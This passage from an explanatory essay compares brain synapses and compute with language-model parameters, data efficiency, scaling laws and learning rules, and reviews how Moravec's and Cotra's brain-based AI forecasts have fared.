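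One of Byrnes's critics replied that synapses have graded strengths, so each has to do its own multiplication. Byrnes accepts that his example leaves out real details and that it is hard to tell which ones matter. His figure of 100 is a guess, but it is no less reasonable than assuming that every synapse counts separately.

### Dettmers's much larger brain

In 2015 Tim Dettmers, a deep learning researcher, used discoveries about dendrites to argue that earlier estimates of the brain's computing power were far too low. He compared each neuron to a small convolutional network. Taking into account each neuron's synapses, the branches of its dendrites and how long signals linger in them, he estimated that the whole brain performs about 10^21 FLOP/s. He considered this a lower bound because it left out the computation done by proteins and genes inside the cell.

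Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s is a million times the 10^15 FLOP/s that Joseph Carlsmith later judged more likely than not to be enough. Part of the difference comes from Dettmers's assumption that most neurons fire 50 to 1,000 times a second. He also attributed almost all the computation to the cerebellum, although some people live without one. Thermodynamics limits a 20-watt brain to about six or seven times 10^21 irreversible steps a second, and a single FLOP normally takes many such steps, so the brain almost certainly doesn't perform 10^21 FLOPs a second.

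Dettmers's figure is better understood as the computation needed for one way of simulating a brain. The usual reply is that aeroplanes fly well without copying birds in detail. Dettmers agreed that engineers needn't copy everything, but asked how they would decide what to leave out. Spieler and colleagues have since answered part of that question for one simulated cell, which they imitated without modelling its ion channels or the shape of its dendrites in detail.

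### An edge detector in a thousand places

The arguments about neurons mostly concern how much a synapse does. Because a brain can't use the same synapse in two places, it may also need more synapses than a machine needs parameters.

Suppose a network has to find vertical edges at 1,000 positions in an image. A simple edge detector multiplies the brightness of each point in a 5-by-5 patch by a connection strength, so it has 25 connections. A convolutional network stores those 25 strengths once and applies them at every position, whereas a brain needs a separate detector for each position.

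| | Convolutional network | Brain-like network |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths to store | 25 | 25,000 |
| Multiplications per image | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Examples per image for learning each strength | 1,000 | 1 |

In this example, one parameter replaces 1,000 synapses. Engineers call this reuse weight sharing. It saves memory but not computation, because the amount of arithmetic stays the same. It also helps with learning, because every position in an image helps train the same 25 numbers, while a detector in the brain has to learn from its own small patch.

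The copies may not be completely redundant. We see fine detail only near the centre of our gaze, and the ground is usually in the lower half of our view, so it can be useful for detectors in different places to differ. A convolutional network that uses the same set of strengths everywhere can't vary its detectors by location.

Vision alone also can't much change the number of parameters needed per synapse across the whole brain, because the visual areas make up only 18% of the neocortex. If a machine needed one parameter per thousand synapses in those areas and one per synapse in the rest of the neocortex, it would still need 82% as many parameters as the neocortex has synapses. A large reduction would require similar duplication throughout the cortex, which Byrnes expects but can't yet demonstrate.

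### Idle synapses and busy parameters

Most synapses are idle at any moment. On Carlsmith's figures, the average synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. A language model that writes 50 tokens a second and uses all its parameters for each token uses each parameter 50 times a second, which is 50 to 500 times as often as the average synapse receives a spike. Such a model with 200 billion to 2 trillion parameters could therefore do as many operations per second as the brain's 10^14 synapses.

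This calculation depends on the model's design. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, so at the same speed an average parameter would be used less than twice a second, which is much closer to the rate of a synapse. Developers evidently find it worthwhile to store many parameters that are idle most of the time, which suggests that idle synapses are useful too.

A fast chip can also save memory by taking more steps. A neuron needs roughly 10 milliseconds to gather its inputs and respond, so the brain can take only about 100 steps in sequence each second. Byrnes compares this to calculating the sine of an angle. A program that must finish in two steps needs an enormous table of precalculated values, but one that can take 200 steps needs almost no table. The brain may store a great deal that a faster machine could calculate when needed, though no one knows how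 much of the cortex works like a table of sines.

### Does a machine have to store every connection?

Byrnes and Jacob Cannell disagree about whether these savings would let a brain-like machine run on a gaming computer. Byrnes thinks they probably would, because 10^14 FLOP/s is more than enough computation and the brain's knowledge would fit in 10 to 100 gigabytes. Cannell replies that a computer would have to store and read the brain's connections in something like their original form, which would take far more hardware.

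He first estimates the computing speed required. Graphics cards reach their advertised speeds only when they multiply full grids of numbers. Each neuron connects to only a fraction of its neighbours, so a grid of all possible local connections would have at least nine zeros for every real connection. That makes 10^15 entries, and updating them 100 times a second takes 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times what Byrnes allows.

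A program that skipped the zeros would still have to read the synapse strengths from memory. At one byte per synapse and one spike per second, it would read 10^14 bytes a second, as much as 100 RTX 4090 cards can read. At 0.1 spikes per second, ten cards could do it in principle, though they read single bytes scattered across memory more slowly.

Storage is a bigger obstacle than speed. The synapse strengths would fill over 4,000 of these 24-gigabyte cards. Cannell estimates that holding a brain-sized network would take about 1,000 graphics processors, but says they could then run about 1,000 copies of the same mind, because every copy can use a strength once a chip has fetched it. That averages about one processor per mind, but running even one mind would still take all 1,000 processors to hold the network.

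Byrnes objects that a machine doesn't have to store a network the way the brain does. For example, the brain may represent an idea by a particular set of active neurons, but a programmer could give the idea a serial number and look it up in a table. He also argues that most memories are dormant at any moment. You might not notice that a painting resembles a friend's drawing from school, then see the likeness immediately when someone mentions the drawing. If your brain searched everything it knew several times a second, you wouldn't have needed the reminder.

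Cannell argues that compressed knowledge takes more computation to use, and gives an example from computer graphics. A neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but it has to use all its parameters to work out the colour of a single point. A large table takes much more space but gives the answer almost at once. He thinks language models are like the small network and the brain is like the table.

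Kimi K3 gives each of them some support. It uses less than 4% of its parameters for each token, so a capable machine doesn't need to use all its stored knowledge at every step, as Byrnes says. But it still has to keep all 2.8 trillion parameters in memory, and developers haven't found a way to compress such a model into a few gigabytes without making it worse.

They also disagree about why the brain has so many synapses. Cannell thinks the brain is large because it has to learn from little experience. A brain can add synapses more easily than years of childhood, whereas AI companies have plenty of text but limited memory. He estimates that the brain's language areas use 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP in about 30 years, compared with 3 × 10^23 to train GPT-3. On his account, the brain needs less computation and far less data because it spreads the learning over a much larger network.

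If he is right, a machine with far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses would need much more training data to match a person's knowledge. Byrnes considers this argument coherent but mostly wrong. He expects that a better learning method would make the extra connections unnecessary, and that a program could update a compressed network directly.

The second idea is possible in some cases. Mathematicians can calculate how certain infinitely wide networks would learn, and they don't have to store infinitely many parameters to do it. But the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of training examples, so a thousand times as many examples take a million times as much computation.

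### The exchange rates that remain

These arguments lead to very different numbers of parameters for a machine that matches a brain with 10^14 synapses.

| What the machine has to reproduce | Parameters per synapse | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Every neuron's spikes, with separate rules for each neuron | 6 | 600 trillion |
| The strength of every synapse | 1 | 100 trillion |
| Connections made of ten synapses each | 0.1 | 10 trillion |
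| The brain's operations per second, at 50 tokens a second | 0.002–0.02 | 200 billion to 2 trillion |
| 100 gigabytes of knowledge, at 4.6 bits per parameter | 0.002 | 175 billion |

The highest rate comes from a simulated rat neuron, so human neurons could raise it, but shared rules and a realistic number of synapses would lower it. The savings in the lower rows overlap, so they can't be multiplied together. For example, duplicate edge detectors are one reason the brain might store so little knowledge in so many synapses.

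A machine that has already learned what it needs would probably need fewer than one parameter per synapse, because it can share weights and do many more steps per second than a brain. A ratio near one is harder to rule out for a machine that has to learn from as little experience as a child gets, because nobody has built such a machine at any size.

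## Can the brain's way of learning explain how little data it needs?

The brain's way of learning could explain part of why it needs so little data, but neuroscientists don't know what rule the brain uses to change its synapses, so they can't measure how much data that rule saves. The main alternative explanation is the brain's size. Experiments with language models suggest that larger networks and better training settings together cut the data needed to about a fifth. That saving is far too small to explain the gap between children and large models, which train on at least 10,000 times as many words as a child hears.

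### More synapses than seconds

A person has about 10^14 synapses and has lived 10^9 seconds by about age 32, so there are 100,000 synapses to train for each second of life. A 13-year-old who has heard 100 million words has taken in about 130 million tokens, or one for every 770,000 synapses. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. They concluded that a model twice as large should train on twice as many tokens. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

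Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which became a common rule of thumb. By that rule, a network with 10^14 parameters should train on 2 × 10^15 tokens. A child who hears ten million tokens a year would need 200 million years to hear them. But the rule only gives the way to reach a given loss with the least compute, and a network that trains on less text still learns something.

### The predicted loss of a brain-sized network

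Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts how much a network will learn:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For each token, a language model's loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and L is the average. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 50 would have a loss of 3.9.

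The constant 1.69 represents the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The term with N is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the term with D is the extra loss from having too little data.

| Network | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized, a child's words | 10^14 | 130 million | 0.01 | 2.20 | 3.9 |
| GPT-3's size, a child's words | 175 billion | 130 million | 0.06 | 2.20 | 3.9 |
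| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Brain-sized, enough data to match GPT-3 | 10^14 | 150 billion | 0.01 | 0.31 | 2.0 |

A loss of 3.9 means the network typically gives the right token a probability of 2%, compared with 14% for GPT-3. Nearly all the difference comes from the data term. If the formula is right, a brain-sized network would need half as many training tokens as GPT-3 to do as well, even with 570 times as many parameters.

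The exact constants don't matter much here. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published plot and found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the constants too coarsely and that their fitting program had stopped too early. The brain-sized network's loss is 3.7 with the unrounded constants and 4.1 with the corrected fit, while GPT-3's stays at about 2.0.

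Extrapolating the formula this far is a bigger problem. The largest model in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, so a brain-sized network is over 6,000 times larger. The smallest training set had 5 billion tokens, nearly 40 times as many as a child hears. Besiroglu and colleagues also found that the formula worked badly for the five models with the least data for their size, which all had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of them had much higher losses than other models with similar compute. A brain-sized network trained on a child's words would have about one token per million parameters, so its true loss could be well above 3.9. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) similarly reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further a model's compute is from that of the models in the fit.

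Even if we knew such a network's loss accurately, we couldn't use it to compare the network with a person. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and estimated from their guesses that English carries 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. At four characters per token, that is a loss of about 1.7 to 3.6. An adult may therefore be much worse than GPT-3 at predicting text and still reason better.

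### Reading the same words again

The formula assumes that the network reads each token only once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, which found that up to four passes through the same text are nearly as useful as new text. The benefit of further passes fades quickly.

The number of useful passes depends on the training settings. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models on a billion tokens, adjusting the parameters more often than usual and rearranging the documents into new sequences on each pass. A model with 1.5 billion parameters kept improving for 32 passes, compared with 8 under more conventional settings. One with 153 million parameters kept improving for 240 passes, compared with 40.

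The larger model stopped sooner because large networks overfit more easily, which means they memorise their training text instead of learning patterns that also hold in new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for this to Hoffmann's formula. In its simplest form it is

P × R × N/U,

where R is the number of extra passes, U is the number of different tokens and P is a constant. N/U was at most 20 in their experiments but would be 770,000 for a brain-sized network trained on a child's words. The penalty can't keep growing in a straight line that far, but it is a good reason not to expect hundreds of passes to rescue such a network.

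Repetition also can't close the gap unless it works extremely well. Even if it made each of the child's tokens as useful as ten new ones, the predicted loss would fall from 3.9 to about 2.85, still far above GPT-3's.

### Is the brain's size the price of learning from little?

Jacob Cannell thinks it is, because a brain can add synapses more easily than years of childhood. In his view, a network's ability depends mainly on its total training compute, and much less on how that compute is divided between size and data. A larger network does more calculation on each example and so learns more from it. It also starts with more random connections, so there is a better chance that some small part of it is already close to a good solution. (Researchers call this the lottery ticket hypothesis.)

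Hoffmann's formula can test the claim about compute. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, which comes to about 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3. Suppose we divide that amount differently:

| Division of GPT-3's training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to Chinchilla | 50 billion | 1 trillion | 1.96 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.00 |
| Brain-sized | 10^14 | 525 million | 3.2 |

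Cannell is right that modest changes in the division hardly matter, but for networks like those in the fit, a division as extreme as the brain's would waste most of the compute.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested the trade-off between network size and data more directly. They trained networks on 200 million tokens of web text, only slightly more than a teenager has heard, with no limit on compute. With standard settings, making the networks larger eventually hurt performance, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

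They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero during training, so that only connections the data keep supporting stay strong. The best setting for the largest networks was over 30 times the usual one. The loss then fell steadily with size, following

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions. (Losses from different studies aren't comparable, because they depend on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens.) This formula gives 3.47 for a network with 1.4 billion parameters and 3.43 for one with 10^14. If it holds, a network 70,000 times larger would improve the loss by only 0.04. Kim and colleagues fitted the curve to just four sizes, but it would have to be badly wrong for brain-like size to make up for the missing data.

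Extra parameters helped more when the researchers used them to build an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately whose predictions are combined. They estimated that an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.17, and that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match it. The largest ensemble they trained, five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the standard method trained on 3.75 times as much data. This is the best evidence for Cannell's view, because it shows that extra parameters can replace some data. But the gap between language models and humans is much larger, since GPT-3 trained on about 2,300 times as many tokens as a 13-year-old has heard, and later models trained on far more.

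*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports another limit on how far a larger network can make up for less data. Hoffmann's formula implies that extra data improves small and large networks by the same amount, but in experiments with 100 to 400 million tokens, it helped large networks more. Extra size therefore helps less when data is scarce, so the formula probably overestimates how well large networks do with little data. Xu and colleagues also hid random tokens of the text so that the network couldn't simply memorise it, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data.

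A single small network can keep most of the benefit of an ensemble. Kim and colleagues had eight networks of 300 million parameters each write new text, then trained one new network of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. A single network of 300 million parameters could also teach a fresh copy of itself to reach a loss of about 3.43, the estimated limit for one network of any size. A brain can't start again with a fresh copy, so it may need extra synapses to get the same benefit.

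### A different algorithm

Steven Byrnes thinks that people learn from little data mainly because the brain uses a different learning algorithm. In his view, people are best at working out how to do things they don't already know how to do. He attributes this ability to learning from rewards and to the kinds of pattern the brain tends to look for, more than to the brain's size.

Cannell points to studies in which the activity of language models predicts activity in the brain's language areas. He takes this as evidence that the two do much the same computation. Byrnes replies with a thought experiment in which the visual cortex is a convolutional network, but scientists have only invented networks without weight sharing. They would find that their networks and the cortex learn similar features in similar layers, and might conclude that they had found the brain's design. The main clue that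 they were wrong would be that the brain needed far fewer examples than their networks did.

This is a good reply, because weight sharing is a design known to reduce the data a network needs without adding parameters. The reply shows that similar activity is weak evidence of a similar way of learning, but it doesn't show that the cortex has a design that saves as much data in learning language.

Byrnes also doubts that the brain is an ordinary network with too little data. If it were, people should keep improving at everything for far longer than a lifetime, but skills often plateau. He acknowledges that ageing makes this hard to interpret. People may also stop improving because they stop trying.

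Beren Millidge thinks a better algorithm is the more likely explanation, though the brain may also have more synapses than is ideal for its data. One of his reasons is that a monkey and a mouse probably receive roughly similar amounts of visual data, yet larger animals have evolved more visual cortex. The extra cortex would help little if data were the main limit. But monkeys live much longer than mice and see in much finer detail, so they probably receive more visual data, which weakens the argument.

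His other argument is that evolution had a strong reason to make learning efficient, while engineers had little reason to as long as they had plenty of text. The recent experiments support this, because researchers found a fivefold improvement with quite simple methods once they began looking for ways to save data.

So far, these improvements have only cut the data needed by a constant factor, and each further doubling of data has helped about as much as before. Kim and colleagues fitted curves for three training methods with between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the exponent on D was 0.23 or 0.24 for all of them. A larger exponent would help far more. In Hoffmann's formula, raising it from 0.28 to 0.40 would make the data term for a child's words about as small as GPT-3's. Frank found that children get increasing returns from each new word while models don't, which suggests that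 children are on a different curve. But maturing brains and growing knowledge could cause these increasing returns even if the rule for changing synapses stayed the same.

Prior knowledge can reduce the data needed for learning. Kim and colleagues also gave extra mathematical training to a model that had already been trained on a lot of text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens, with their predictions combined, did better than one trained on 73 billion with the usual settings, a data saving of over 17 times. Some of this saving came from better settings and from using eight models, but it was much larger than the saving for networks trained from scratch.

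### Why neurons can't easily use backpropagation

Any network that learns has to work out which connections to change, and in which direction, after an error. This problem is called credit assignment. Artificial networks solve it with backpropagation, which passes errors backwards through the network.

Suppose an input of 1 passes through a connection of strength 0.5 to a middle unit, then through a connection of strength 2 to the output. The output is 1, but it should have been 2. Backpropagation changes each connection in proportion to its effect on the output. A small increase in the later connection raises the output by half that amount, because the connection multiplies a signal of 0.5. The same increase in the earlier connection raises the output by twice that amount, because the later connection doubles the signal. With a learning rate of 0.1, the later connection grows by 0.05 and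 the earlier one by 0.2.

A computer can do this easily, but in the brain, information about a synapse's strength has no obvious route to an earlier synapse on another cell. Synapses carry signals in one direction, so the brain would need a separate set of backward connections whose strengths matched the forward ones. It would also have to send error signals backwards without disturbing the signals the neurons were already carrying, and keep a record of how active each neuron was when the error occurred.

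Approximations avoid some of these problems. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the backward connections don't have to match the forward ones. If the backward connections are random and fixed, the forward connections gradually adjust until the errors become useful. *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), by Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and three colleagues, suggests that feedback in the brain may push each neuron's activity towards a value that would have produced a better result, instead of carrying separate error signals. Nearby synapses could then adjust based on the change in activity, using only information available at the cell.

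These proposals make it plausible that the brain does something like backpropagation, but they don't explain why the brain would need less data. An approximation of backpropagation might well need more. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested several brain-inspired methods, which worked on simple images but did much worse than backpropagation on a large collection of photographs.

### Settling before learning

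In 2024 Yuhang Song, Millidge and colleagues proposed a learning rule that might work better than backpropagation in some conditions. Backpropagation changes the connections first, and the network's activity changes as a result. Under their rule, the activity first settles into a pattern that fits the correct answer as well as possible, and the connections then change to make that pattern easier to produce.

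A small example shows why the order matters. Suppose the sight of a kettle on the stove activates one inner unit, and that unit makes a person expect a whistle and steam. All three connections have a strength of 1. One day the whistle is broken, so there is steam but no sound.

Backpropagation weakens both the connection to the whistle and the connection from the kettle to the inner unit. Because the steam prediction also depends on the kettle connection, the person now expects less steam, even though the steam appeared as usual. Under the settling rule, the sight of the kettle and the steam both pull the inner unit towards 1, while the silence pulls it towards 0, so it settles at 2/3. The connection to steam then grows to make up for the inner unit's lower activity.

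| | Expected whistle | Expected steam |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After one step of backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| After one step of the settling rule | 0.92 | 0.99 |

With the settling rule, the network learned less about the whistle in this step but lost far less of what it had already learned. For the same improvement on the whistle, the rule added less than a third as much error about steam.

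Song and colleagues found that their rule learned better than backpropagation in several situations that animals face, such as learning from one example at a time, from few examples, or in a changing environment. Learning from one example at a time may be especially important. In Min's initial experiments, networks did best when they processed about 262,000 tokens before each adjustment, and worse when they adjusted more or less often. At the average rate in Frank's recordings, a child would need about eleven days to hear that many tokens. Children learn much faster than that, so the brain must be able to change often without the harm that frequent changes did to Min's networks.

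But Song and colleagues used small networks and simple tasks, and letting a network settle takes many steps on an ordinary computer. Nobody appears to have trained a large language model this way, let alone shown that such a model needs less text. The largest measured reductions in the data language models need all come from networks trained with backpropagation.

### Replay during sleep

A brain can also learn from the same experience more than once. When a rat runs along a track, cells in its hippocampus, a structure important for memory, fire in an order that follows its route. The same cells often fire again in that order while the rat sleeps, but several times faster. Rats learn routes less well if experimenters interrupt this replay. According to a leading theory, the hippocampus stores new events quickly and then replays them to train the cortex slowly, mixing new memories with old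 ones so that the new ones don't overwrite the old.

Replay probably can't explain much of the data gap through repetition alone. If a child's brain replayed the day at ten times normal speed for an hour each night, it would cover ten hours, or slightly less than one extra pass through the words the child heard. Even if that helped as much as hearing twice as many words, the predicted loss would only fall from 3.9 to 3.5.

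The brain may do better by replaying selectively, since surprising events are worth repeating more often than small talk. It may also recombine events into new examples. Kim's networks gained a lot from training on text that another network had written, so a brain could plausibly learn from experiences it had partly made up. Nobody has measured how many fewer words of real speech a child would need to hear as a result.

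### How the learning rule affects the upper bound

If the brain's learning rule extracts more from each example than backpropagation does, a brain-sized machine trained by backpropagation on a child's data might fall well short of a person. Even if one parameter could do the work of one synapse, the number of synapses would then be an upper bound on the parameters that the best possible method needs, but today's methods might need more with that little data.

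If backpropagation learns as well as the brain's own learning rule, a machine trained with it should need no more size or data than a brain, as long as it also gets a child's senses, inherited structure and chances to act. A loss of 3.9 from training on words alone would then show how much those other advantages matter.

The brain's learning rule could also be worse than backpropagation. Hinton suggested this in 2023, because language models store far more facts than any person knows, using far fewer connections than the brain has. If the brain has so many synapses because its learning rule uses them poorly, a machine should need fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. But the models learned those facts from trillions of words, so this doesn't show that backpropagation learns well from a few million words.

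The brain's learning rule may learn more from each example than backpropagation does, even if it makes poorer use of each connection. To test this, researchers would have to train the same network once with each rule, on the same data and with only about as much of it as a child receives. So far they have made such comparisons only in networks too small to hold a conversation.

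## How have predictions about AI based on the size of brains fared?

Forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when computers would match it and when AI would match people. The hardware predictions have done fairly well. The best-known prediction about AI, Ajeya Cotra's from 2020, now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because she underestimated how quickly training methods would improve. But neither result is a good test of the brain estimates, because computing power grows so fast that a thousandfold error in them moves the predicted date by only a few years.

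### Moravec and the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina because scientists understand its circuits better than those of the cortex. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have as much computing power as a brain in the 2020s. The calculation, which also appears in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, has three steps:

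1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. That makes ten million detections per second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^14 instructions per second.

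The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that every part of the brain does as much computation per cubic millimetre as the retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec describes an earlier estimate that started from the same billion instructions but scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13, a tenth as much.

Moravec checked the larger figure against Deep Blue, which had about a thirtieth of that computing power when it beat Garry Kasparov at chess. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply only a thirtieth of his brain's power to something as strange as chess. But nobody has measured that fraction, and the computing power needed for good chess depends on the program. Paul Christiano cites tests suggesting that modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. If Deep Blue's program had as much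 room for improvement, the same reasoning would imply that Kasparov could apply only 1/1,500 of his brain's power to chess, which is no less plausible than 1/30.

The hardware prediction came true anyway. The RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022, comes close to his 10^14 instructions per second. (A FLOP isn't quite the same as an instruction, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.) In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10^16 operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023, but the RTX 4090 is about 250 times slower than that.

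People disagree about whether Moravec also predicted when human-level AI would arrive. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) reads Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* as predicting it for about 2010, when Moravec expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations per second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano calls this reading uncharitable and thinks Moravec meant some time between 2010 and 2030. Gwern adds that Moravec thought researchers needed the hardware before they could start, not that it guaranteed quick success. The prediction has therefore failed on Yudkowsky's reading but could still come true on Christiano's. By Moravec's estimate, people had enough computing power years before they knew how to use it.

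### Cotra's biological anchors

While Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation needed to train one. Her report forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, she treated the brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough to train a general intelligence. It isn't obvious what counts as training a brain, so she used six different answers, which she called biological anchors.

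The **lifetime anchor** is based on the computation one brain does while growing up, and the **evolution anchor** is based on the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Nearly all of the evolution total comes from nematode worms, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the forecast that used these anchors.

Three more anchors assume an artificial network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. Their training compute is

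FLOP per second × number of examples × seconds per example.

The last quantity, the horizon, is how long the network must run before it gets feedback on its performance. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, whereas one learning to run a company might get it only after a year. Yudkowsky's essay gives the report's figures as roughly 10^16 FLOP per second and 10^13 examples, so each second of horizon adds about 10^29 FLOP.

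| Anchor | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^24 |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of one second | 10^29 |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of one day | 10^34 |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of one year | 3 × 10^36 |
| All of evolution | 10^41 to 10^45, depending on who does the sum |

The sixth anchor, based on the genome, keeps the brain's computation per second but sets the network's number of parameters to roughly the number of bytes in the genome, about 775 million. A network with fewer parameters needs fewer examples, so training it takes much less computation than training a brain-sized network with the same horizon.

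The evolution anchor is not a safe upper bound, even though evolution did produce us, because it includes only the computation done by nervous systems. Repeating the process on a computer would also require simulating a world for the animals to live in, which could take far more computation.

Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it. She then estimated how soon companies could afford the required training, given their spending, the price of chips and improvements in training methods. *Biological Anchors*, a review of the report, gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

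### Past the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to test, because companies have already passed it. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, then in 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, it performs 10^24 FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about a third of that in 2020. As of September 2025, Epoch's largest published estimate of training compute was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 500 times the anchor. The compute in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year, so the largest runs of 2026 may use nearly 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

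Uncertainty about how much computation the brain does can't explain the difference. Joseph Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s implies 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over a lifetime, and training Grok 4 used five times the upper lifetime figure.

One explanation is that the anchor was too low for today's methods. A lifetime's computation is enough only for a machine that learns as efficiently as a person, and current models need far more words than a child hears.

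The other explanation is that the systems the anchor predicted have largely arrived. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that AI can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and many that take hours, and is close to doing some that take a day. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this by estimating how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

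A model that fails half of its two-day tasks is still far from reliable. METR's tasks are also mostly in software, where answers are fairly easy to check. The retrospective cites an estimate that AI would need to handle projects that take weeks or months before it could greatly speed up its own development.

Much of the disagreement between these explanations is about what counts as general intelligence. Someone who requires broad knowledge and useful work on a computer may think current models qualify, while someone who requires a machine to learn an unfamiliar job from a few weeks' experience will think they don't.

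Even if Grok 4 did pass, 5 × 10^26 FLOP wouldn't be the minimum, because xAI was trying to build the best model it could, not an adequate one with as little compute as possible. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model as good as Grok 4 would need only 10^24 FLOP by about 2031. The lifetime anchor would then have been a good estimate of how much compute can be enough, but a poor guide to how much the first such model would use.

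### Why the forecast was late

In 2022 Cotra moved her own median forecast to 2040. The next year Tom Davidson published a version of her model in which AI speeds up its own development, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared both models' assumptions with Epoch's data. It reported that Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and chip prices but badly wrong about training methods, which they expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. The actual improvement was about 200% a year.

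Cotra had relied mainly on a study of six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019. The last needed 44 times less compute than the first to reach the same accuracy, so the compute required halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, a halving every two to three years, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. Later work found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like this image classification task. She had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

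"Effective compute" combines the amount of computation with how efficiently the methods use it. The two forecasters expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, which happens to equal the actual growth in compute alone, but effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, the expected rate produces a 600-fold increase and the actual rate a 140,000-fold one. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's predicted date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

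The retrospective takes this as evidence that the basic approach was sound, but it is weak evidence that the brain estimate was right. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a machine that needs 1,000 times more compute than expected arrives only about three years late. The retrospective also notes that the forecast barely changes when every anchor is removed except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. Even if human-level AI arrives in 2030, the brain estimate could still be wrong by a factor of a thousand, which would leave the minimum size of a general intelligence largely unknown.

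### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues that we can learn almost nothing from the anchors. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky says that they use computation just as differently, and that the argument from FLOP seems better only because we know less about how thinking works in either.

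For example, he notes that the brain makes up for its slow neurons by running many of them at once, while a chip can take a billion steps in a row each second. A fast chip can imitate many slow processors by taking their steps in turn, but the reverse isn't generally possible. Neurons are also noisy, and by his estimate they use about half a million times more energy than physics requires. He is therefore confident that a mind could run on less computation than a brain uses. But the amount any real project needs depends on how much its engineers know about building minds, and we can't learn that from neuroscience.

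Carl Shulman, a researcher, defended the emphasis on compute in the comments on the essay. He argued that the computing power available to AI researchers has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few, and that experiments suggest hardware has contributed more to progress than software has. He concluded that forecasters should pay most attention to compute because it is the input that has changed most.

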